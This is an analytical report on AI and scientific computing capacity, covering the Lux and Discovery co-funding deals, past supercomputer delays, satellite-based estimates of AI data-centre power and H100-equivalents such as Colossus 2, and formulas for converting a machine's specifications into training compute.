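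Co-investment can save time because the laboratory has less public money to secure before work starts. Choosing a partner directly is also quicker than running a competition. But Lux also had advantages unrelated to who paid. AMD was already selling the MI355X, the servers were a standard HPE product, and Oak Ridge had a building ready. Discovery, by contrast, needs processors and accelerators that AMD had not yet released when the department announced the system. Any customer willing to buy existing products could therefore have saved some of the same time.

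In exchange, the public gives up half of the machine's available time. Oak Ridge offers 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, where a node is a server with eight GPUs and a node-hour is one hour's use of it. Half of these, 1.75 million, go to the Genesis Mission, enough to keep 200 nodes (1,600 GPUs) busy all year or to run all 500 nodes for about 146 days. The public share is about 40% of the 4.38 million node-hours that 500 nodes could provide in a year. The 880,000 node-hours not offered presumably cover maintenance, faults and idle periods.

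The other half is for AMD's development and testing and for paying customers. A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period, so five customers buying the minimum would fill the private half.

Suppose a machine is useful for five years after the early opening date. Half of it for five years gives the public as many hours as all of it for two and a half. Judged only by hours, the partnership is therefore better for the public only if it brings the opening forward by more than two and a half years. Verdict expects Discovery's first users in 2029, between two and three years after Lux's opening, so the two routes are about equal on this crude measure.

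Outsiders can't tell how good the deal was for the public, because the department gave only a combined figure of more than $1 billion in public and private money for Lux and Discovery. If AMD paid half the cost of Lux, the public received roughly what it paid for, but if AMD paid a tenth, it got its half very cheaply.

At Argonne, the public share could be smaller still. The July request is for organisations to co-fund the centre or reserve capacity in it, with the aim of avoiding public funding for most of the infrastructure. Investors who put in $6 billion will probably expect a large part of the machine's time. A national laboratory's name on a machine therefore no longer reliably indicates how much of it scientists can use.

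### Earlier delays

Aurora shows how badly a traditional procurement can be delayed. The department announced it in 2015 as a 180 petaflop/s machine due in 2018. Intel then cancelled the processor the design depended on, and in 2019 the department announced a new contract for a much larger Aurora, due in 2021. Intel's new accelerator was also late. Researchers got access in January 2025, nearly ten years after the first announcement. Susan Coghlan, who directed the project at Argonne, said it had required entirely new technologies at an unprecedented scale.

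Frontier and El Capitan did better, but neither met its original date in a form that researchers could use:

| Machine | Announced | Promised | First use | Delay after the promised period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (second contract) | March 2019 | 2021 | January 2025 | About 37 months |
| Frontier | May 2019 | 2021 | April 2023 | About 15 months |
| El Capitan | August 2019 | Late 2022 | November 2024 (benchmark) | About 23 months |
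| Lux | October 2025 | Early 2026 | November 2026 | 7.5 months |

Part of each delay comes from comparing different kinds of date. The promised dates for the three older machines were for delivery, and a machine of that size needs many months of installation and testing before it can open. Frontier's hardware did arrive in 2021. An analyst estimating when capacity will be usable should still count the whole delay, because laboratories usually promise delivery dates.

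Lux had the shortest delay in months but the longest relative to its schedule, taking two and a half times as long as planned. It still went from announcement to opening in under 13 months, far faster than the others, while Frontier took almost four years. Lux is also much smaller, with an HPL score about a sixth of Frontier's, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

### How fast private companies build

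xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled the number of GPUs in another 92 days. Colossus therefore reached about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux in less than a third of the time.

However, the 385 days for Lux run from the announcement, while xAI's 122 days run from the start of work on the site and leave out the earlier planning and chip orders. xAI also used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines, so it did not have to put up a building or wait for a full grid connection. A private company can also keep a project quiet until it is well under way, which makes its projects look faster than a laboratory's when measured from the announcement.

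Satellite images and permits give a fairer comparison. Epoch AI uses them, along with company disclosures, to date three milestones for large American campuses: the start of land clearing or construction, the first operation, and the date total facility power reaches 1 gigawatt (about 770 megawatts of IT power).

These dates are estimates too. Unless there is better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. That allowance alone is longer than xAI's entire claimed build, which indicates how much time the existing factory saved. Images and permits also come at intervals, so a campus may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when analysts first see that it has passed 1 gigawatt. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when its computers are running.

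Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of the fastest pace so far. xAI bought the site in March 2025, and by November 2026, about 20 months later, its total power, including overhead, was about 1.6 gigawatts. Solstice was originally a 200-megawatt project, so construction is unlikely to be the main reason it still has no date. The search for investors is a more likely reason.

### Discounting a list of announcements

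These records are enough for a simple rule to turn announced machines into expected capacity:

1. Count a machine in full if users can already run jobs on it, at the size open today.
2. If it uses chips that were on sale when it was announced, take the end of the promised period and add eight months, roughly the delay of Lux.
3. If it needs chips that were not yet on sale, add two years. That is close to El Capitan's delay and lies between Frontier's and Aurora's.
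4. If it has no date or no funding, count nothing yet, and list it separately.

When later news about a machine contradicts the result, a new estimate should start from that news. For example, Equinox's Blackwell chips were on sale in 2025, so the rule predicts that it will open at the end of February 2027. But if Equinox was still in planning in June 2026 and then takes as long as Lux did from announcement to opening, it will open in about July 2027.

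| Machine | End of promised period | Expected opening | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | March 2026 | Open | 4,000 |
| Equinox | June 2026 | July 2027 | 10,000 |
| Mission | December 2027 | End of 2029 | Not given |
| Vision | December 2028 | End of 2030 | Not given |
| Discovery | December 2028 | End of 2030 | Not given |
| Solstice | None | Not counted | 100,000 |

The eight-month estimate is based on one machine and the two-year estimate on three, so these dates could easily be wrong by a year. The date for Mission is probably too late. Nvidia had planned to send Los Alamos a first server with the new processors in summer 2026, which suggests the chips are much closer to ready than Aurora's were at the same stage. For Discovery, the two years already include the gap between delivery in 2028 and first users in 2029, so an analyst shouldn't add that gap again.

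Lux, Equinox and Solstice, the machines with published chip counts, have 114,000 GPUs in total. Under the rule, 4,000 of these are available at the end of 2026 and 14,000 (12%) at the end of 2027. Fewer are available for public research because of the split on Lux.

Solstice makes up 88% of the total and has no date. If the July request concerns Solstice, and Argonne finds its investors by early 2027, the 18-month first phase would end in mid-2028. With the same eight months added, the machine would open in early 2029. It belongs in the separate list until someone signs a contract to pay for it.

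## Tracking the AI data centres that the rankings leave out

Solstice is planned to have 100,000 GPUs, while Colossus 2 had about 440,000 installed by June 2026. Outsiders have to estimate the capacity of unlisted sites like Colossus 2 from satellite images, permits and whatever the owners disclose.

### How analysts measure a site

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat from a large AI site is usually too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts get from an image of that equipment to an amount of computing capacity:

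1. Find the site. Leads come from news, company statements, permits and searches of satellite images. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having large cooling units outside, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby.
2. Estimate the IT power. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans. They multiply the two numbers and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.
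3. Estimate the number of chips. Divide the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server, the network and other computing equipment.
4. Convert to H100e. Multiply the number of chips by their peak 8-bit speed and divide by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

If the owner has disclosed the number of chips, analysts calculate the IT power from that number and check it against the cooling. This is more reliable, but owners' statements need checking too. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives two sizes for the first Colossus, 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but satellite images at the time showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

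Permits reveal things that images can't, such as how many more buildings an owner plans. Diesel generators need air-quality permits, which list the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity is often close to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity.

The cooling model can be very accurate. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, it estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit states that the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. In other cases where the analysts had a reference value, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

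The model can also fail badly, as it did when the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and it returned 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. It doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

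The analysts compare several sources where possible. For Stargate Abilene, they had six estimates of each building's total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Choosing a figure and reading the images both take judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to reproduce.

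The type of chip matters as much as the power. When analysts don't know which chips a site uses, they assume it has the ones its owner was buying about three months before it opened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists the first Colossus at 276,000 H100e and 340 megawatts, or about 810 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 has newer chips and provides about 1,175 H100e per megawatt. An analyst who assumed Colossus 2 had the same mix of chips as the first Colossus would underestimate its computing capacity by almost a third, even with the right figure for power.

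### Working through Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the best-documented large site because its owner had to describe it to investors. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing includes chip counts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines the filing with dated satellite images.

An image from September 8, 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, by SemiAnalysis, a separate research firm, had counted 119 in late August and also estimated about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The filing later listed about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first cluster.

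Epoch AI takes that to mean the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives an IT power of 239 megawatts. Each chip has a peak 8-bit speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 2.53 times that of an H100, so 110,000 chips amount to 278,000 H100e. Without the filing, an analyst who took the chillers' 200 megawatts as the IT power would have estimated about 92,000 chips and 233,000 H100e, 16% lower.

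The later phases follow the same calculation:

| Date | Chips installed | Server power (MW) | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 | 946 | 1,112,000 |

The June figures are less certain than the first two rows. The filing described the last 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion, and The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* also lists them as planned. The analysts saw roughly enough equipment for this phase and concluded that SpaceX had completed it. But they calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the electricity supply about 900, both slightly less than the estimated 946.

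With the general error factor of 1.4, the true IT power in June was probably between 680 and 1,320 megawatts. Epoch AI uses a smaller factor of 1.3 for the computing capacity of record-setting sites, which gives a range of 860,000 to 1.45 million H100e. The range for Colossus 2 should be narrower than either of these because its owner disclosed the chips.

### Why the estimate rose by a third in three days

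Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e on November 27, 2026, and at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e on November 30. Epoch AI gave no reason for the change in either listing.

The most likely explanation is that part of a third building had started operating. In August, the analysts projected that this building would add 585 megawatts and 712,000 H100e by February 2027. The November increase, 300 megawatts and 363,000 H100e, is 51% of each figure. A correction to the estimates for the older buildings would be unlikely to be so close to half of the planned expansion.

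If so, the earlier estimate of 946 megawatts was accurate in June but had become out of date, presumably because the site grew in the following five months. This matters for rankings because Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was first by power on November 27, and Colossus 2 was first three days later.

Some changes are just edits to the database. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was missing from the top five on November 27 but back on November 30, with 676 megawatts. Others are ambiguous. Google's Omaha site had about 140,000 H100e in the June 2026 data and 199,000 in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), published that September. Google could have installed more chips, or the analysts could have changed their assumption about which chips it uses.

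### The record from 2019 to early 2025

Satellite tracking covers only recent years. The best public source for the longer history is the dataset Pilz and colleagues published in 2025. They collected candidates through automated Google searches and existing lists, then looked up each system's chips, opening date, owner and location by hand. Most of the useful information came from company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs and a database of notable AI models. The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

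The dataset's overall coverage was 10 to 20%, but it included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Google's chips are underrepresented because the company uses them internally and rarely says where they are.

Pilz and colleagues calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. These systems' 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. The systems' power requirements doubled every year.

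One footnote in the paper gives the speed of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led in 2019, as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips with a peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 3.5 × 10^18 in total. Colossus, at 2 × 10^20, is therefore over 50 times as fast, as the main text states. The footnote's figure would make it only about six times as fast.

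The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. With the corrected number, Colossus was about 58 times as fast as Summit just over six years later, which is growth of only 1.9 times a year. The higher rate comes from a line fitted to the new systems of 2019 to 2025, while Summit was one of several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far above that line. Pilz and colleagues caution that these early machines mainly did scientific research, so they may not be directly comparable with later ones.

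### Growth of the largest site since 2024

The largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, when the first Colossus took the record. Sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta held the record at different times before Colossus 2 did. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten records set by then and found that the largest site's computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. That line reaches about 1.45 million H100e at the end of November 2026, almost exactly the capacity Colossus 2 had then.

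The difference between the estimates of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year doesn't establish that growth sped up. When the analysts varied the sizes and dates at random within their error ranges, most of the fitted rates were between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes both estimates. The two studies also use different measures, the 16-bit speed of systems in the top ten and the 8-bit capacity of whole sites.

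The record for power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its doubling time at ten months as of September 2026, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Together, the two growth rates imply that capacity per megawatt at the largest sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for energy efficiency up to 2025.

These were the largest sites on November 30, 2026:

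| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

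Stargate Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because New Carlisle's Amazon chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Abilene's recent Nvidia chips. A ranking by power, such as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), therefore orders the sites differently from a ranking by compute.

### Checking the total against chip sales

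ITPro reported that the 96 sites Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100e. To calculate their share of the world's capacity, analysts need an independent total, and the best one comes from chip sales.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a database that estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from financial reports and analysts' figures. In January 2026, the database's total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents. By June, its estimate for all sales through 2025 was 20.2 million. The two figures are consistent if the January total left out the last quarter of 2025, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of global capacity at seven months. Three months of growth at that rate would turn 15 million into 20 million.

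If chips take three months to go from sale to use, those 20.2 million were running by the end of March 2026. The tracked sites had 5.2 million then, or 26%. For December 3, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. If the 15.8 million H100e were 46% of the total, the world had about 34 million, with a range of 20 to 53 million. That range is too wide to test whether global capacity was still doubling every seven months.

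The other half is probably in several places:

- Smaller data centres. Inside the United States, Epoch AI generally tracks only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis sells a model covering 5,000 facilities, about fifty times as many.
- Older data centres. With some exceptions, the data leave out those that opened before 2024, including many that hold earlier generations of chips.
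- Sites that nobody has found or measured, especially outside the United States.
- Chips that owners have bought but not yet switched on. If installation takes longer than three months, the world total in use is smaller and the coverage is better than it looks.

Sales estimates also omit smaller chip makers such as Cerebras, Groq and Intel, though Epoch AI doubts that including them would change the results much. A more serious concern is that the two databases partly rely on each other. The analysts use chip ownership to infer what is inside some data centres, and they use data centres to infer how many chips xAI and Amazon own. They try to exclude the circular parts from the calculation, but chip sales are not a fully independent check for every company.

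### How many large sites opened in each half-year

One way to count large installations is by the date each site first passed a fixed size. The June 2026 data allow this for about two years. The table below gives the number of tracked sites that passed each of three sizes, and the total capacity added at all tracked sites.

| Period | Passed 100,000 H100e | Passed 200,000 H100e | Passed 300,000 H100e | Capacity added (million H100e) |
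|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| January to June 2025 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| July to December 2025 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| January 1 to June 11, 2026 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3.9 |

Three more sites were due to pass 100,000 H100e by the end of June 2026, which would have brought the count to 17. By this measure, large installations accelerated strongly while new entries on the TOP500 fell. The rise is much weaker at a threshold of 200,000 H100e, and at 300,000 all of it occurs in the last period.

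Part of the increase at 100,000 H100e comes from better chips. At the efficiency of the first Colossus, a site needs about 123 megawatts to reach this size, while the first cluster at Colossus 2 needed only 86. So a builder who kept opening sites of the same power at the same rate would pass the threshold more often.

The uncertain dates are a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects 80% of its dates for sites that never held the record to be within six months of the true date. Eight of the 14 crossings in 2026 fall between May 8 and June 10, just before publication. One of them, at Meta's site in Jeffersonville, Indiana, is dated exactly 90 days after the previous observation, which looks like an assumed interval. If all eight sites passed the mark after June, the count for the first half of 2026 would be six, the same as for the previous half-year. The capacity added would still be about 2.8 million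 H100e, up from 2.1 million. The evidence is therefore stronger for an acceleration in capacity than for an acceleration in the number of sites.

Better detection can inflate such figures, most of all when an analyst compares successive versions of the database. Epoch AI started the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and had 99 a year later. Most of that increase came from research rather than construction, and the 99 include sites that are not yet running.

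Comparing the total capacity in successive versions has the same flaw. The total tripled from 5.2 million H100e in March 2026 to 15.8 million in November. If coverage had stayed at 26%, the November total would have been about 9 million, so roughly two thirds of the increase came from higher coverage, probably because the analysts found more sites.

The table avoids most of this problem by using one version. Analysts can use old satellite images to date a site's growth, so a late discovery doesn't automatically count as a late opening. Coverage within the June version was still uneven over time. Its sites add up to about 1.6 million H100e in mid-2025 and 3.8 million at the end of that year. If world capacity doubled every seven months to reach 20.2 million in March 2026, the sites covered about 20% of it in mid-2025 and 25% at the end of the year, compared with 26% in March. Correcting for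 the difference would raise the count for the first half of 2025 from four to about five, and the trend would still be upward.

The effect could be stronger if the analysts missed large sites much more often in 2025 than in 2026. For the true count in the second half of 2025 to be 14, they would have to have missed eight sites and found only six. That seems unlikely for installations of this size in the United States, since searches focus on the largest sites, but it is harder to rule out abroad.

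Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the power of data centres above 100 megawatts proposed in the first half of 2026 was in line with the record level of 2025. New proposals were therefore no longer obviously accelerating, and the acceleration in completed capacity came from projects that owners had started earlier.

### Owners and countries

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of AI computing capacity. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. Industry's true share was probably higher than 80%, because companies often don't publicise their machines, whereas public laboratories usually do.

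Five American hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro. Capacity at the tracked sites was similarly concentrated in June 2026, when Google had about 22%, Meta and Microsoft 17% each, Amazon 14%, SpaceX 11% and Oracle 8%. Google owned none of the largest sites, but had the largest total because it had chips at 13 medium-sized ones.

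Shares by user would differ from shares by owner. Anthropic owns none of the large sites but uses New Carlisle, two Amazon sites in Mississippi, all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100e, since Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

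Pilz and colleagues put 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a later tally of public data on GPU clusters, gives 77.6% and 10.8%. Both sources cover only a sample of capacity. The American share was about 93% in the June 2026 site data, but the data collection deliberately favoured the United States. More sites may follow elsewhere, as North America's share of proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence.

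The estimates for China are the weakest. The June data contain a single Chinese site, Alibaba's Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100e, or less than 2% of the tracked total. If China still had about 15% of the world's capacity, the site data missed nearly all of it. Some places don't publish permits online, Chinese substations are often inside ordinary-looking buildings, and analysts who don't know which chips a site contains can't reliably estimate its computing capacity from its power. Pilz and colleagues add that Chinese owners may have become more secretive.

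Analysts have begun to estimate the capacity of the missing sites one at a time. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Based on the size then listed for Colossus 2, that is about 78,000 H100e, too small for a count of sites above 100,000. The 8-bit measure may also make Chinese sites look smaller, as it did in the 2025 data.

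## Converting a machine's specification into training compute

A site's capacity in H100e is a speed. A developer cares more about training compute, the total FLOP spent on training a model, which also depends on how long the run lasts and how well it uses the chips:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds × share of the machine used

For example, suppose 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each spend one day (86,400 seconds) on a single job at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Pilz and colleagues reverse this calculation, dividing a known model's training compute by the length of the run and by 40% to find the peak performance the developer needed.

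### The five terms

**The number of chips** comes from the owner's specifications, a filing, or an estimate based on cooling. A second published figure can often confirm it. For example, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists Lux as having "4,000+" chips and a 64-bit peak of 317 petaflop/s. TechRadar divided that peak by AMD's peak figure for one chip and got about 4,030 chips.

**The peak speed per chip** causes the most mistakes. The correct figure is the dense speed for the number format used in training. Vendors' higher "sparse" figures also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The chip can skip them only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern (structured sparsity), and large training runs generally can't use this feature because most of the numbers in a model aren't zero during training.

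These are the peaks of the chips first planned for Solstice (Nvidia's Blackwell, in its GB200 version) and of those in Lux (AMD's MI355X), in petaflop/s per chip:

| Number format | GB200, sparse | GB200, dense | MI355X, sparse | MI355X, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 20 | 10 | – | 10.1 |
| 8 bits | 10 | 5 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 16 bits | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 64 bits | – | 0.04 | – | 0.079 |

AMD labels its sparse figures clearly. Nvidia lists 360 petaflop/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5 per chip, which is the sparse figure. In a footnote to its specifications for the GB300, a later version, Nvidia says that such figures assume sparsity unless otherwise noted. SemiAnalysis gives the GB200's dense 16-bit speed as 2.5 petaflop/s per chip. Nvidia's table also has a column for a "superchip" containing two of these chips, and anyone who takes its 10 petaflop/s as the dense speed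 of one chip gets four times the right answer.

**Utilisation** is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%, a common planning value. The Information reported that xAI's utilisation was much lower in recent weeks, at around 11% on about 500,000 Nvidia chips. At that rate, they do as much useful work as 137,500 chips at 40%. The source was one person who had seen an internal memo, and the figure appears to cover all of xAI's chips, so its largest run may have achieved higher utilisation.

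Frontier training runs usually last weeks or months. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the ten largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025. If the trend held, a developer who trained for 90 days one year would train for about 126 days the next.

**The share of the machine** is 1 if a single job has all of it, which is rare on scientific machines. Even a "full system" job on Lux may get fewer than 4,000 chips, because other services occupy some of the servers.

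On a shared machine, training compute can be easier to calculate from the hours a user has. Lux has eight chips per node, so the minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours gives the customer 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, that is 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Four machines over 90 days

The examples below all assume a 16-bit training run that uses the whole machine for 90 days at 40% utilisation. This is equivalent to 36 days at full speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and 40% of that is 3.11 million, so each machine's training compute in FLOP is its peak 16-bit FLOP/s multiplied by 3.11 × 10^6.

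- Lux: 4,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP/s. Over the run, 10^19 × 3.11 × 10^6 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
- El Capitan: 22% of the 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s of Colossus = 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over the run, 4.4 × 10^19 × 3.11 × 10^6 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Solstice, as first announced: 100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 = 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Over the run, 2.5 × 10^20 × 3.11 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A site of one million H100e: 10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 FLOP/s. Over the run, 10^21 × 3.11 × 10^6 = 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

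The site in the last example is about the size of Stargate Abilene and could do a hundred times as much training as Lux. Laws that impose duties based on training compute would therefore treat runs on the two machines very differently.

The Lux result assumes that one project gets every node for three months, or 1.08 million node-hours, which is 62% of the Genesis Mission's annual allowance. El Capitan's result is even more theoretical, since the machine exists to maintain nuclear weapons and its owners are unlikely to lend all of it to a model developer for three months.

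The El Capitan figure is consistent with one benchmark result. The machine reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a lower-precision benchmark, which is 38% of the 44 exaflop/s assumed here. This shows that the machine can sustain about this speed on at least one large calculation, though training is a different workload.

The main weakness in the calculation for the million-H100e site is its assumption that each H100e provides 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, because Epoch AI defines the unit by 8-bit speed. The assumption holds for chips that run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, such as the H100, the GB200 and the MI355X. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the American systems average 1.07 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits per H100e, but the Chinese ones average 1.7 × 10^15. So a Chinese site could do about 60% more 16-bit training than an American one with the same number of H100e.

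Published comparisons between machines need the same care. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, said that Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but Lux's 16-bit peak is less than a quarter of El Capitan's. He may have been comparing something like Lux's 4-bit peak of 40 exaflop/s with El Capitan's 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which gives a ratio of 2.4. That would compare a theoretical peak in one format with a measured speed in another.

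### How far the results can move

The next table uses the same peak speeds but changes the other assumptions. The 11% is xAI's reported figure, while the 50% and the durations of 30 and 180 days are illustrations.

| Machine | 11%, 30 days | 11%, 90 days | 40%, 90 days | 50%, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 2.9 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
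| Solstice | 7.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| One million H100e | 2.9 × 10^26 | 8.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

For any one machine, the highest estimate of training compute is 27 times the lowest. A short, inefficient run on Solstice would use less compute than the standard run on El Capitan, even though El Capitan has less than a fifth of Solstice's peak performance. But the lowest estimate for the million-H100e site is still above the highest estimate for Lux. An analyst can therefore use the formula alone to rank machines whose speeds differ by a factor of a hundred, but must know something about how the owners use them to rank machines whose speeds differ by a factor of five.

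The number format adds another factor of up to two. A developer who trains in 8 bits on Lux starts from a peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^19. The real gain is usually smaller, because some steps need more than 8 bits and memory and the network don't become twice as fast.

### Why HPL rank misleads

HPL-MxP sets the machine the same kind of problem as HPL. The machine may do most of the arithmetic in a shorter format, provided that it then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The ratio of the two scores shows how much a machine gains from lower precision. These are TOP500 results from June 2026:

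| Machine | HPL rank | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan | 2 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Frontier | 3 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| JUPITER | 5 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 times |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

(One TOP500 page gives El Capitan's gain as 9.6, because it divides by an older HPL score.)

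LineShine is 16 times as fast as SoftBank's CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. JUPITER's HPL score is less than half of LineShine's, but their HPL-MxP scores are almost the same, and JUPITER draws 16 megawatts while LineShine draws 42.

The difference comes from the chips. LineShine has only central processors, which TOP500 gives as the reason for its modest gain. CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the GB200, whose dense 16-bit peak is over 60 times its 64-bit peak. The ratio is about 32 for the MI355X in Lux. A machine whose chips use most of their circuits for short number formats ranks low on HPL but trains models well.

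CHIE-4's HPL score also gives a minimum for its number of chips. If each chip has a 64-bit peak of 0.04 petaflop/s, like the GB200, the machine needs at least 3,385 of them to score 135.4 petaflop/s. Their combined 16-bit peak would be at least 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which gives 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the standard 90-day run, close to the result for Lux.

A similar estimate for LineShine has to start from its HPL-MxP score. If it could train at 7.92 exaflop/s for 90 days, it would perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same method gives 1.3 × 10^26 for El Capitan, which is close to the formula's result. LineShine ranks first on HPL and El Capitan second, but LineShine would do less than half as much training. In June, experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place didn't mean China had the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

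HPL-MxP is also an imperfect guide, because its rules don't specify a number format. ABCI 3.0, another Japanese machine, has two scores on the same list, 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s. We would expect a difference of about a factor of two if the operators had run the benchmark once in 8 bits and once in 16. An 8-bit run could also explain part of CHIE-4's large gain.

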